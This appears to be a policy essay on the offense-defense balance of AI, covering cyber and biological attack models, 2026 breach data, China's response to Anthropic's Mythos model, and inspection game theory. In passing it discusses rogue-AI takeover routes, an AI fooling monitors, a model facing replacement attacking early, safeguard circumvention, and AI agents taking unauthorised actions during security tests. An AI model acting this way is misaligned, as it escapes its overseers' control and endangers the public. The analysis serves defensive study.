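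The average balance between attack and defence across all technologies is a poor guide to the danger, because a capable attacker will choose the weakest route. Suppose three independent safeguards protect each route to a takeover, and each safeguard stops nine attempts in ten. An attempt then succeeds one time in a thousand. If one more route has only a single safeguard, an attempt there succeeds one time in ten, and adding safeguards to the other routes does not change that. Eli Tyre, whom Herd quotes, argues that conflict between AI systems will tend to move towards technologies that favour attack and that an owner can develop cheaply or quietly.

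Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI has no single balance between attack and defence, since the same system may favour attack in one field and defence in another. They think attackers often have the advantage, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything.

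The single-domain argument is valid, but it is unclear in how many domains success would be enough by itself. A rogue AI could get money and computing power by hacking alone, but people would still run the power stations and could turn them off. A pathogen might kill most of humanity, but then nobody would be left to maintain the AI's data centres unless it already had robots to do the work. A plan to take over and survive probably has to succeed in several domains one after another, which gives defenders several chances to stop it. The single-domain argument is much stronger when the attacker only wants to destroy.

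### Why very large attacks might fail

In a post on the blog Windows on Theory, Barak plots damage against an attacker's effort as an S-shaped curve. As effort increases, damage grows slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so the last steps towards killing everyone are extremely hard. In his view, a change in the balance between attack and defence stretches or compresses the curve but doesn't change its shape. If a new technology made attackers ten times as effective, they could do with 100 units of effort what used to take 1,000, but causing extinction would still take vastly more effort than a massacre.

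Barak gives no figures. His curve is plausible for bombings, shootings and break-ins, where an attacker needs more people or equipment for each additional target. It is less plausible for a contagious disease, because releasing a pathogen may take about as many people and as much equipment whether it kills a thousand people or a million.

He also argues that detection favours the defender. His former colleague Butler Lampson used to say that the alarm, rather than the lock, keeps burglars out of a house. If a model's refusals are the only obstacle to getting help with a weapon, someone can keep rephrasing the request until one version works. If the company also investigates suspicious requests, each attempt could lead to arrest.

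In 2009 the security specialist Richard Bejtlich described a network security version of this argument, the "intruder's dilemma", in which the defender needs to notice only one sign of an intruder to begin an effective response, and bigger incidents leave more signs. David Bianco calls it the attacker's dilemma. If each step of an attack has a 5 per cent chance of giving it away, an attack of ten steps has a 60 per cent chance of going unnoticed, one of fifty steps 8 per cent, and one of a hundred steps less than 1 per cent.

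Herd's secret factories would involve thousands of steps. They would need chips, metals and a lot of electricity, and suppliers or neighbours might wonder where these were going. But the calculation assumes that each step carries a separate risk of detection, whereas an AI that has learned to fool one monitor may be able to fool it every time. Human conspiracies also fail because any member can talk, as Edward Snowden did, and copies of a single AI system might be more loyal to one another. Herd suggests that a coalition of AI systems could watch for hidden projects, but this might require surveillance of everyone.

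Detection, like the threat of sabotage, deters only attackers with something to lose. A system that expects its owner to delete it anyway may see little reason to hold back. But the philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that a model facing replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of winning. Such early, badly prepared attacks would be dangerous, but they would give defenders a warning.

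Attackers have to defend themselves too. A rogue AI that has taken over a data centre must keep out defender AIs, which can use hacking skills to break back in. An advantage for attack in cyberspace could therefore help the defenders remove the rogue, provided they can find it and it hasn't made too many copies of itself. They would still need permission to enter the machines it was using.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest

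The balance may also depend on how much both sides spend. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modelled land invasions and a common kind of cyberattack, and found that in both cases, as attackers and defenders invest more, attackers benefit at first and defenders later.

Their cyber model concerns zero days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose that a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. The defender has missed a share (N − D)/N of all the flaws, so the average number of zero days the attacker obtains is

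A × (N − D)/N.

The table applies this formula to a program with ten flaws.

| Flaws the defender finds | Zero days if the attacker finds the same number | Flaws the attacker must find to expect one zero day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 10 | 0 | Impossible |

When the attacker and defender both search only a little, they seldom find the same flaws, so the attacker can use most of what it finds. As they search more, their discoveries overlap more. Once each side is finding more than half of the flaws, further searching by both reduces the number of zero days (flaws that only the attacker has found), which falls to zero when the defender has found every flaw.

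In this model, no single ratio of defender to attacker resources is safe at every level of investment. A defender that finds five of the ten flaws can have two and a half times the attacker's resources and still expect to miss one flaw that the attacker finds. But if the defender finds nine, it can expect to miss one only when the attacker finds all ten. The lead that Barak's defenders need could therefore grow at first and then shrink as AI makes both sides more productive.

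Real software may be a long way from complete safety. If a large system has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 99 per cent of them, the attacker still knows of about ten that the defender missed, and may need only one. Programmers also keep adding new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that defenders would have a decisive advantage in the long run if they could find most of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appeared.

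In the basic model, the flaws one side finds are independent of those the other finds. But if attackers and defenders use much the same AI models, they will probably discover many of the same flaws. This helps the defender, who can repair whatever both have found. It also gives some support to LeCun's case for open models, as long as defenders start using each new model as quickly as attackers do.

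### Cyberattacks in 2026

In September 2026 Dave Chismon, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that AI was helping attackers more than defenders. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports his explanation that an attacking program can easily tell whether it has succeeded, because the break-in either works or fails. A defending program often has no such signal. It also works on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the disruption it was meant to prevent, so a person has to weigh each action. Software makers had been issuing patches at record rates that summer, and there had been no comparable rise in attacks.

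In early November, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received patches for more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

Three weeks later, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining cheap open models with software that lets AI agents carry out a whole attack. Most of this software was originally written for authorised security tests. The best-known of these tools, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission. But *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported the agency's view that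 none of the exploited weaknesses was new and that good practice could prevent nearly all of the attacks. The tools are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although later ones may be stealthier.

AI-assisted attacks can require little skill. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, quotes Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike on one such attack, against a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without explaining how. Within 90 minutes, the AI agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send commands to a database.

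The NCSC's two November statements are compatible, because the patches mostly fixed newly discovered flaws while the attackers used old ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model does not cover these attacks, because in it a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it. But someone has to install the repair on every machine, which can take years. Barak's example is MD5, a method for checking that data is unaltered. Researchers knew of its weaknesses in 1996 and had practical attacks by 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020.

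Faster patching can also cause damage. According to Johnson, the mass patching of flaws found by AI appears to have partly caused recent outages in the United States. An owner that tells its defender AI to patch everything at once may therefore bring down its own network, but waiting for people to approve each change gives attackers more time.

The British evidence is somewhat encouraging for optimists, since the defences mostly exist and organisations need only use them. But many organisations have neglected basic security for decades despite repeated warnings. A rogue AI could start gathering computing power from their networks without having to defeat the best-protected ones.

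Japan's figures are more dramatic and harder to interpret. The country's data regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, received 166 reports of personal data breaches through unauthorised access in April, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to its summary *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026). The daily rate rose from about 10 in September to 52 in October. There were only 1,256 reports in the whole of the previous fiscal year, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

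The regulator's table does not mention AI, although *Double Trouble* (2026) states that AI tools powered many of the attacks. The October count is preliminary. When a contractor loses a client's data, both may report the incident, and *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) suggests that such cases have become more common. Double counting could therefore explain part of the fivefold rise, but hardly all of it. The count also leaves out banks and telecommunications companies, so the true number may be higher.

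The breaches became much more frequent without becoming much larger. Among those where the company knew how many people were affected, about 7 per cent in October affected more than 100,000 people, compared with 5 per cent over the previous six months. This roughly fits Barak's curve, in which AI makes small attacks easy while large ones remain hard. But the companies did not yet know the size of 197 of the October breaches, and some of those may turn out to be large.

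These patch counts and breach reports allow only a rough comparison of how much AI has helped defence and attack. A thousand patches may matter less than one unrepaired flaw in a widely used program, and one flaw may lead to hundreds of breaches. A proper test would follow a set of flaws and record when AI found each one, when owners installed the repair and when attackers first exploited the flaw. It would also compare them with similar flaws from before these AI tools existed.

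The NCSC issued a more worrying assessment on 1 December in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute has built, in which the testers had planted no flaws, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC advised organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours. Good practice could have prevented nearly all of the autumn's attacks because they relied on known weaknesses, but it will be less effective against models that can find new ones.

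Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the undergrowth. Organisations that fix their old weaknesses may emerge more secure. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, too, a dangerous period comes before a safer one. The optimist therefore has to hope that no very capable rogue AI appears before the safer period begins, and that rival owners don't attack one another in the meantime and do lasting damage to their relations.

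### Biological and physical attack

Even if defence has the advantage in cyberspace, attack may have it elsewhere. A software company can send a patch to a billion machines overnight, but there is no equally fast way to protect a billion people from a virus. *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, points out that a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. AI might design the vaccine in a day, but factories and clinics would still need months to get it to everyone.

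Garfinkel and Dafoe left pathogens to future work, but their explanation of why defence eventually gains suggests two requirements. Defenders must be able to stop an attack at any point they fully protect, and they must eventually be able to protect every point. The Maginot Line met only the first requirement. It held where it was built, but it did not cover the Belgian border, so the Germans went around it. A program contains a limited number of flaws, so a defender can hope to find them all, but the number of possible pathogens is vast, and a vaccine against one may do nothing against another. General measures such as clean indoor air and good masks come closer to covering every route, because they work against many airborne diseases, including unknown ones.

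Defenders also learn much less from experience in biology than in cybersecurity. Thousands of small cyberattacks in 2026 showed organisations where they were weak. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* argues that people usually make technologies safer by trying early versions and correcting the faults, and that they can hardly do this with technologies that could cause a catastrophe. A society might have no chance to practise before the worst pandemic. An infection that spreads for weeks before anyone falls ill would also escape the early detection that the attacker's dilemma depends on.

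There are also reasons for optimism. Making a biological weapon takes equipment, materials and laboratory skill, and companies that synthesise DNA can screen their orders. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a millionfold, yet biological attacks have not become noticeably more common or deadly. This suggests that cheaper technology alone does not lead to more attacks. The evidence is weaker for AI, because AI could supply the planning and expertise that would-be attackers have lacked.

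For missiles, Garfinkel and Dafoe think greater investment by both sides probably favours the attacker at every level of investment, because interceptors would get in one another's way before they could form a solid wall. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target, and the attacker fires ten missiles against ten interceptors, two missiles get through on average. If each side fires a hundred, twenty get through. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover around a target, coordinate closely and attack several enemy drones in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible, but far from certain, that large enough swarms would favour the defence.

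A government that wants protection from every kind of attack will therefore have to prepare in fields where defence is weaker than in cyberspace, and some of those preparations will worry its rivals. Air filters give other countries no reason for fear. But to develop vaccines against pathogens that do not yet exist, scientists may have to study how someone could make those pathogens, and another government could easily mistake that research for a weapons programme.

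## How China responded to Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of organisations, led by large American companies, an AI model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, so they could repair their systems before attackers reached them. By the end of June a Chinese security company had announced its own version, and its founder had compared the two to nuclear deterrents. This sequence is consistent with premise D, which says that empowering one side's defenders causes a rival to arm, but it doesn't establish that cause, because the Chinese company had been working on its system for two years.

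### What Anthropic built and who received it

Anthropic launched the programme on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve founding members, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic did not plan to release to the public. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own products and in open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use.

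Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another flaw had survived for 16 years in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had hit five million times without detecting it. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. It found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance and wrote many programs to exploit them.

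Defenders, like attackers, want working exploits. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that tried Mythos Preview, thought the model's clearest improvement was in combining flaws into a working proof, because engineers can act on such a finding without first checking whether it is real. An intruder who obtained the same proof would have much of an attack ready. Glasswing therefore covered two of the five tasks that an owner might give a defender AI: the harmless one, patching, and the ambiguous one, finding flaws in widely used software.

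Some of the benefit reached China, though not for software that only Chinese organisations use. Anthropic reported the three flaws above to the people who maintain the software, and anyone in China who installs their fixes is safer. For many flaws that had not yet been fixed, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, short codes that will let it prove later what it knew and when, without revealing the flaws now. Chinese officials could tell from these that an American company knew of many ways into software that Chinese organisations use, but not what those ways were.

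Anthropic also put China first in a list of states whose hackers had threatened civilian infrastructure and military readiness. It wrote that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI, and that it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials. Anthropic probably meant these passages to reassure the American government, but the Chinese government could read them too.

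Other countries were left out too. 马's *全球紧张“AI挖漏洞”,中国提供新方案*, published in late April in the Chinese edition of the state newspaper Global Times, noted that no South Korean company was on the list and that the head of Germany's central bank wanted access for affected institutions. Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June, according to WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026).

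Less than two weeks later, the American government told Anthropic to suspend access to the newer Mythos 5 and its sister model Fable 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Officials reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used it. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) adds that their evidence was unclear and that Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with the company. CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026) reports that the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners" on 26 June.

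### From a request for access to a Chinese equivalent

In the first known Chinese response, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff for access to Mythos at a private meeting in Singapore in April, and they refused. TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which retells a New York Times report, adds that the news alarmed officials at the White House National Security Council, and that American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. Chinese engineers could have used Mythos to repair their own networks or to learn to break into American ones, so each government could easily have thought its own reading of the request was the obvious one.

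Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360, argued for a Chinese equivalent that same month. He told the Global Times that a defender's systems would look like a sieve to an attacker with an ability like that of Mythos, so China had to develop the ability too. By then 360 said its own AI agent had found nearly 1,000 unknown flaws.

China also agreed to open government talks on AI with the United States when the two countries' presidents met in Beijing in May, according to *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. Governments can arm and negotiate at the same time, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for much of the Cold War, so the talks are only weak evidence against premise D.

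On 24 June, at a cybersecurity conference in Beijing, Zhou presented Tulongfeng, an AI system that finds software flaws, as "China's version of Mythos". He also presented Yitianzhen, which automates network defence. AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Zhou called AI that finds flaws a strategic asset that could protect critical infrastructure and also bring an offensive advantage. Without it, he said, China risked "one-way transparency", in which Americans could examine Chinese systems but the Chinese could not examine American ones. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) quotes his argument that a domestic equivalent would give China a "reciprocal strategic deterrence capability", like that of nuclear-armed states. Zhou publicly stated his reasons for matching an American system, whereas McNamara had to infer his action-reaction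 phenomenon from Soviet behaviour.

It is less clear how well Tulongfeng works. The company said it had found 3,432 flaws, more than three times its April figure, but Chinese authorities had confirmed only 105, about 3 per cent. Zhou admitted that Chinese models were still 20 to 30 per cent behind in basic ability. His company tries to close the gap by combining them with its experts' knowledge, its records of past flaws and automated tools. OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*, a summary of the April evidence, notes that other researchers had disputed some of 360's discoveries or received credit for them. Experts thought the system sped up separate stages of research but did not match the reasoning Anthropic described.

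Another Chinese rival, GLM-5.2 from the company Z.ai, came out the same month. *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (Mallett, 2026) reports that researchers found it as good as Mythos at detecting flaws, although weaker in general. That claim calls for caution because British and American testers found in July that Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, was far behind the best American models at hacking. Still, anyone could download GLM-5.2 and remove its safeguards, so it could worry American officials even if it was somewhat worse than Mythos. *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) describes a wider effort by security companies and state universities to build AI agents and train specialists for defence and attack.

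Chinese officials spoke more cautiously than Zhou. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that officials privately feared the United States could turn the model into an offensive weapon. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, was the first senior official known to name the model in print. His ministry runs China's intelligence service and secret police. According to *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026), Chen's article appeared on 13 September in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Chen listed six dangers of AI and named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI was making it much easier to find flaws and turn them into weapons.

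As Martin (2026) points out in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, and he left out China's own hacking operations. He also criticised foreign export controls and "closed-source ecosystems". His article is good evidence that the Chinese government was worried, but not that it built anything in response.

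In November, after a British government review named China as the country best placed to launch AI-powered attacks on Britain, the Global Times article *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* (Guo and Li, 2026) quoted Xiao Xinguang of the Chinese security company Antiy. He said that Western countries wanted to keep their ability to attack others with AI while denying their targets the right to build a deterrent. Zhou had argued in June that China needed such a deterrent, but Xiao went further by presenting it as a right.

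### The reported use by the National Security Agency

In early June, the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spy agency, to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. People familiar with the arrangement told the newspaper that Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran (Paganini, 2026, *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*). It was unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only adapted the model. Neither Anthropic nor the agency had confirmed the arrangement when WinBuzzer wrote about it.

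If the report is right, Chinese suspicion was partly correct, and the episode is not a pure security dilemma. A Chinese official who believed that American spies would use Mythos against Chinese networks may have been well informed. Clearer labels on defensive systems would not have reassured that official, because labeling Mythos as defensive would have been wrong.

American fears were partly correct too. *Dark models* (Lee 2026) describes a Chinese contractor group, whose employer's clients included the Ministry of State Security and the army, that scanned and attacked foreign networks from 2018 until June 2026. Its targets included NASA and the US Senate. Lee also cites a Taiwanese security firm's finding that hackers affiliated with the Chinese state more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for some of the work. According to Tom's Hardware's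 *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, the American rationale for using Mythos offensively was that America's adversaries would surely use such tools as well. Zhou gave much the same reason for building Tulongfeng. So fear may still explain much of what each side did, since even a government content with the existing order may spy on a rival's networks for warning of an attack.

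The report also strengthens premise C, that rivals cannot tell which use an owner intends. Anthropic may have meant Glasswing as purely defensive. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* describes the company's legal fight with the Pentagon, which began because Anthropic wanted to limit the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. But it was apparently willing to help the NSA break into foreign networks. A Chinese planner who fully believed the Glasswing announcement would still have had to guess what the American government would do with the model, and within two months newspapers were reporting that the NSA used it for offense.

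### Three explanations

China's response could have come from fear of a defensive programme, from knowledge of actual American operations, or from plans that China already had.

The dates suggest that actual operations were not the main cause of China's response. On 27 April, more than five weeks before the Financial Times report, Zhou said that China must have this ability. Axios had reported in April that the NSA was using Mythos Preview, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Engineers Deploy Inside NSA to Run Mythos Cyber AI*, but the April Global Times article did not mention the agency. Chen wrote three months after the Financial Times report and still accused nobody of using the model against China. He may have kept quiet about what his ministry had detected, since intelligence agencies seldom reveal what they know. Still, the early Chinese complaints were about what Mythos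 could do and who was allowed to use it. The Global Times's English edition cited the report about the NSA as a grievance in November, though it repeated that the engineers' part in active operations was unclear.

The evidence that 360 was following existing plans is stronger. 李 (2026), in *让Agent挖漏洞*, calls Tulongfeng the result of two years of research, which would mean work began in about mid-2024, long before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Mythos. Insurance Journal's *China’s 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026), published in April, also describes an AI agent that 360 had announced "in recent months". The timing of Zhou's June launch may have had more to do with the conference where he spoke than with Mythos, because the conference was the fourteenth in a series and an obvious place for a security company to show new products.

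Even earlier, the Chinese government had backed contests to develop software that finds, repairs and exploits flaws automatically, according to *Robot Hacking Games* (Cary, 2021). Schneier's *AIs as Computer Hackers* reports that China had held at least seven of them since 2017, with teams from universities, the military, and companies such as Baidu and Tencent. Government strategy papers linked the technology to Xi Jinping's goal of making China a "cyber powerhouse", and CSET, the research centre that published Cary's study, expected the Ministry of State Security's hackers to benefit. China would therefore probably have built something like Tulongfeng even if Anthropic had never existed.

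But China could still have sped up an existing programme in response to Mythos, and the programme itself may have begun as a reaction to the United States. DARPA, the American military research agency, held its first Cyber Grand Challenge, a similar contest for automated systems, about a year before the first Chinese one. If China held its 2017 contests in response, then fear also explains the existing plans, and the first American move came ten years before Mythos. Chinese strategists might also have wanted the technology regardless of what the Americans did, since it is useful against many other countries.

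Zhou's commercial interest makes his warnings harder to judge. Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a “Chinese Mythos”* (2026) notes that he promoted his own company's product in the same speech in which he called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon". His industry was also in trouble. 王, in *当漏洞正被AI重新定价 360想打造中国版Mythos*, reports his remark that an outsider to the industry, meaning Anthropic, might put security companies out of business. He put the average cost of finding a valuable flaw with AI at under $1,000, when buyers had been paying millions for the best ones. Zhou therefore had a strong incentive to tell the state that it needed a deterrent and that his company could supply one.

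That does not make the fear imaginary. Zhou's pitch would have been a poor one if his customers in government had not been worried already, and Chen, who had no product to sell, wrote about the same danger. (Intelligence ministers do compete for budgets, and a foreign threat helps.)

Tokyo's Sakana AI launched a model as an alternative to Anthropic's at about the same time as 360 (Constantin, 2026, *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*). Japan is an American ally and has little reason to fear an American attack on its networks. Loss of access and the chance of a sale were apparently enough to produce a rival product there, so they could also explain part of what happened in China, though not the talk of deterrence.

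Chinese engineers may have their own motives. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who expects AI to ruin his career but keeps building it because other companies would do so anyway. He also says he does not trust Anthropic to share the most advanced AI with everyone, but he does not mention cyberattacks. Not all Chinese developers were building up hacking capabilities, since Moonshot cut hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro in October.

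Most likely, China already had a programme, and Mythos made it more urgent and easier to justify. That supports a weaker form of premise D: a rival that is already arming does so faster when the other side's defenders gain power. Nobody outside China can say how much faster. The public record consists mostly of a company's product and officials' statements, and does not show whether the government increased its spending.

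### Evidence that could decide between them

Better evidence would help, because each explanation calls for a different policy. Reassurance would work if China was acting out of fear, and American restraint in espionage would work if China was responding to real operations. Neither would do much if China's programme was going ahead anyway.

| What to look for | If China feared a defensive programme | If it was answering American operations | If it was following existing plans |
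|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese spending, hiring and use of computing power | A jump soon after April | A jump after China detected intrusions | Growth at the earlier rate |
| Where its systems search for flaws | Mainly in software that Chinese organisations use | Mainly in networks used by American agencies | Wherever customers or spies find flaws most valuable |
| Response to an offer of access to Mythos | It slows its own programme | It continues until the operations stop | It accepts, and continues anyway |
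| Reasons given in internal documents | China's exposure and its exclusion | Particular break-ins | Contracts and long-term plans |

A little of what the second row describes is already public. When Zhou launched Tulongfeng, he announced "Rock Shield", an alliance he openly compared to Glasswing. According to 雷峰网's *360发布“中国版Mythos”图龙锋*, the alliance gives Chinese makers of chips and operating systems, and operators of critical infrastructure, early use of 360's tools. Zhou said China should find and fix its own flaws before others did. Kylin, one of the operating systems involved, has few users abroad, so a flaw in it would be of little use against the United States.

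But Tulongfeng also found flaws in Windows and Microsoft Office, which both countries use. Microsoft acknowledged some of these discoveries. But Chinese law also requires firms to report flaws to the authorities, so American officials have to assume that the Ministry of State Security could learn of whatever 360 finds, even if Zhou intends only to protect his customers. Chinese officials have to make a similar assumption about Anthropic and the NSA.

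Anthropic could test the third row deliberately. In October, it began letting qualifying security professionals apply for different levels of access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1. If it let a few Chinese teams use one of these models to repair software that both China and the United States depend on, China's reaction would show how much exclusion had mattered. American officials would probably object, as they did to the request in Singapore, because the teams could also use what they learned to attack.

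### Human attackers and rogue systems

Glasswing was a defence against human attackers. Anthropic's announcement focuses on criminals and hostile states, and Chinese critics were worried about American spies. Nobody had to decide whether to let a foreign defender AI into a data centre to remove a rogue system. The episode is therefore only indirect evidence about joint defence against rogue AI, and it can be used to argue either side.

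China's response lends support to the objection, because Glasswing was about as mild as a serious defensive programme could be. Its members worked on their own products and on shared software, and Anthropic reported flaws to people who could fix them. If that was enough to prompt talk of nuclear deterrence, a defender that pursued a rogue system across borders would presumably cause far more alarm. The optimists can reply that a rogue AI would threaten both the Chinese and American governments, whereas American hackers threaten only China's, so a government that refuses to share a weapon with a rival might still share it against a common enemy.

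The November Global Times story gives some reason to doubt this. Guo and Li mention that Britain's AI Security Institute had caught AI agents, some of them running on Mythos 5, taking unauthorised actions during security tests. One agent had created fake online identities to get into secure systems. This was an early sign that owners might lose control of such systems, which Chinese regulators had named as a core risk in September. But Xiao cited the finding as evidence that Western countries had discovered these abilities first and had no right to accuse China.

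## How much verification would reassure a rival

A government that wants to know whether a rival is arming could try to check how much compute the rival has, what its AI systems can do, what it allows them to do, and what they would do if ordered to attack. Compute is the easiest to check, because chips fill large buildings and draw a lot of power, and adding many more takes months or years. Checks of capabilities and permissions go out of date much sooner, because the owner can retrain the system or change its settings after inspectors leave.

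The objection to balance-of-power optimism depends mainly on how a defender AI would respond to an order to attack, and nobody can inspect that response before the owner gives the order. Better alignment doesn't help, because a perfectly aligned defender AI would attack on command. A rival would prefer a system that reliably refused such orders from its owner, but the rival would still have to worry that the owner could train the refusal away.

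Inspectors therefore have to check what an attack would require. Two governments could, for example, split the credentials that let a defender AI leave its home network, so that neither could send it abroad alone. Each would then need to know only that this control worked and that the other had no copy running elsewhere without it. Ruling out such a copy is harder, and it brings inspectors back to counting chips.

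### The detection threshold

In the two-owner game, an owner should show restraint only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Verification lowers that threshold. Let p be the probability that the rival shows restraint, as before, and let d be the probability that an owner detects its rival's arming early enough to match it. If it does, both end up armed and each get a payoff of 2.

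An owner that restrains gets 4 if the rival restrains too. If the rival arms, the owner gets 2 when it finds out in time and 0 when it doesn't, or 2d on average. Restraint is therefore worth

4p + 2d(1 − p).

An owner that arms against a restrained rival gets 3 if it stays hidden and 2 if the rival catches it, which averages 3 − d. Against an armed rival it gets 2. Arming is therefore worth

(3 − d)p + 2(1 − p).

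Restraint is at least as good when p(1 + d) ≥ (2 − 2d)(1 − p), which simplifies to

p ≥ (2 − 2d)/(3 − d).

Detection reduces what a trusting owner loses to a cheat and makes cheating less attractive. The middle column of the table gives the result. The last column covers the harder case, in which a rogue AI threatens two restrained owners. Mutual restraint is then worth only 2.5, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, and the same steps give p ≥ (2 − 2d)/(1.5 − d).

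| Chance of timely detection (d) | Trust needed in the basic game | Trust needed if mutual restraint is worth 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | No amount is enough |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

In the basic game, even mediocre verification can make restraint worthwhile. An owner that is 63 per cent sure its rival will hold back still has to arm if it has no way to check, but it can hold back too if it has a 50 per cent chance of catching a cheat. In the harder case, a 50 per cent chance makes almost no difference, but any better chance turns the prisoner's dilemma back into a game in which both owners will hold back if they trust each other enough. The quality of verification needed therefore depends on how badly the owners need strong defenders against a rogue AI.

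Inspections can also raise false alarms. Suppose inspectors report monthly, with a 5 per cent chance each time of wrongly announcing that someone has armed. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46 per cent. If every alarm sets off an arms race, that is also the chance that two honest owners will end up armed. Inspectors can usually catch more cheats by treating weaker signs as proof, but then they also accuse more innocent owners.

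### Speed and copying

Inspectors have to discover a secret programme early enough for the rival to respond, so d falls when AI progress speeds up, even if the inspectors are as good as ever. Suppose they have a one-in-five chance each month of noticing the programme, which gives its owner a decisive lead after twelve months, and the rival needs four months to catch up. Only a discovery in the first eight months leaves the rival enough time, so d is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 0.83, and the trust needed is 0.15.

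If progress is twice as fast, the lead becomes decisive after six months. If the rival still needs four months to build data centres and get approval, the inspectors have two months, d drops to 0.36, and the trust needed rises to 0.48. Even if the rival halves its response time, d is only 0.59.

A doubling in the pace of AI progress is realistic. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that progress at the company is roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. The plausible range is about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). At that rate, a treaty with a fixed inspection schedule would get weaker each year even if nobody broke it.

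Copying further shortens the period in which inspection is useful. Unlike a missile, a finished AI model is a file that can be copied, so its owner may have copies in ten other places by the time inspectors find the data centre that trained it. Inspectors who rely on tracking compute therefore have to catch a forbidden model during training. Running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the original, so it is much easier to hide.

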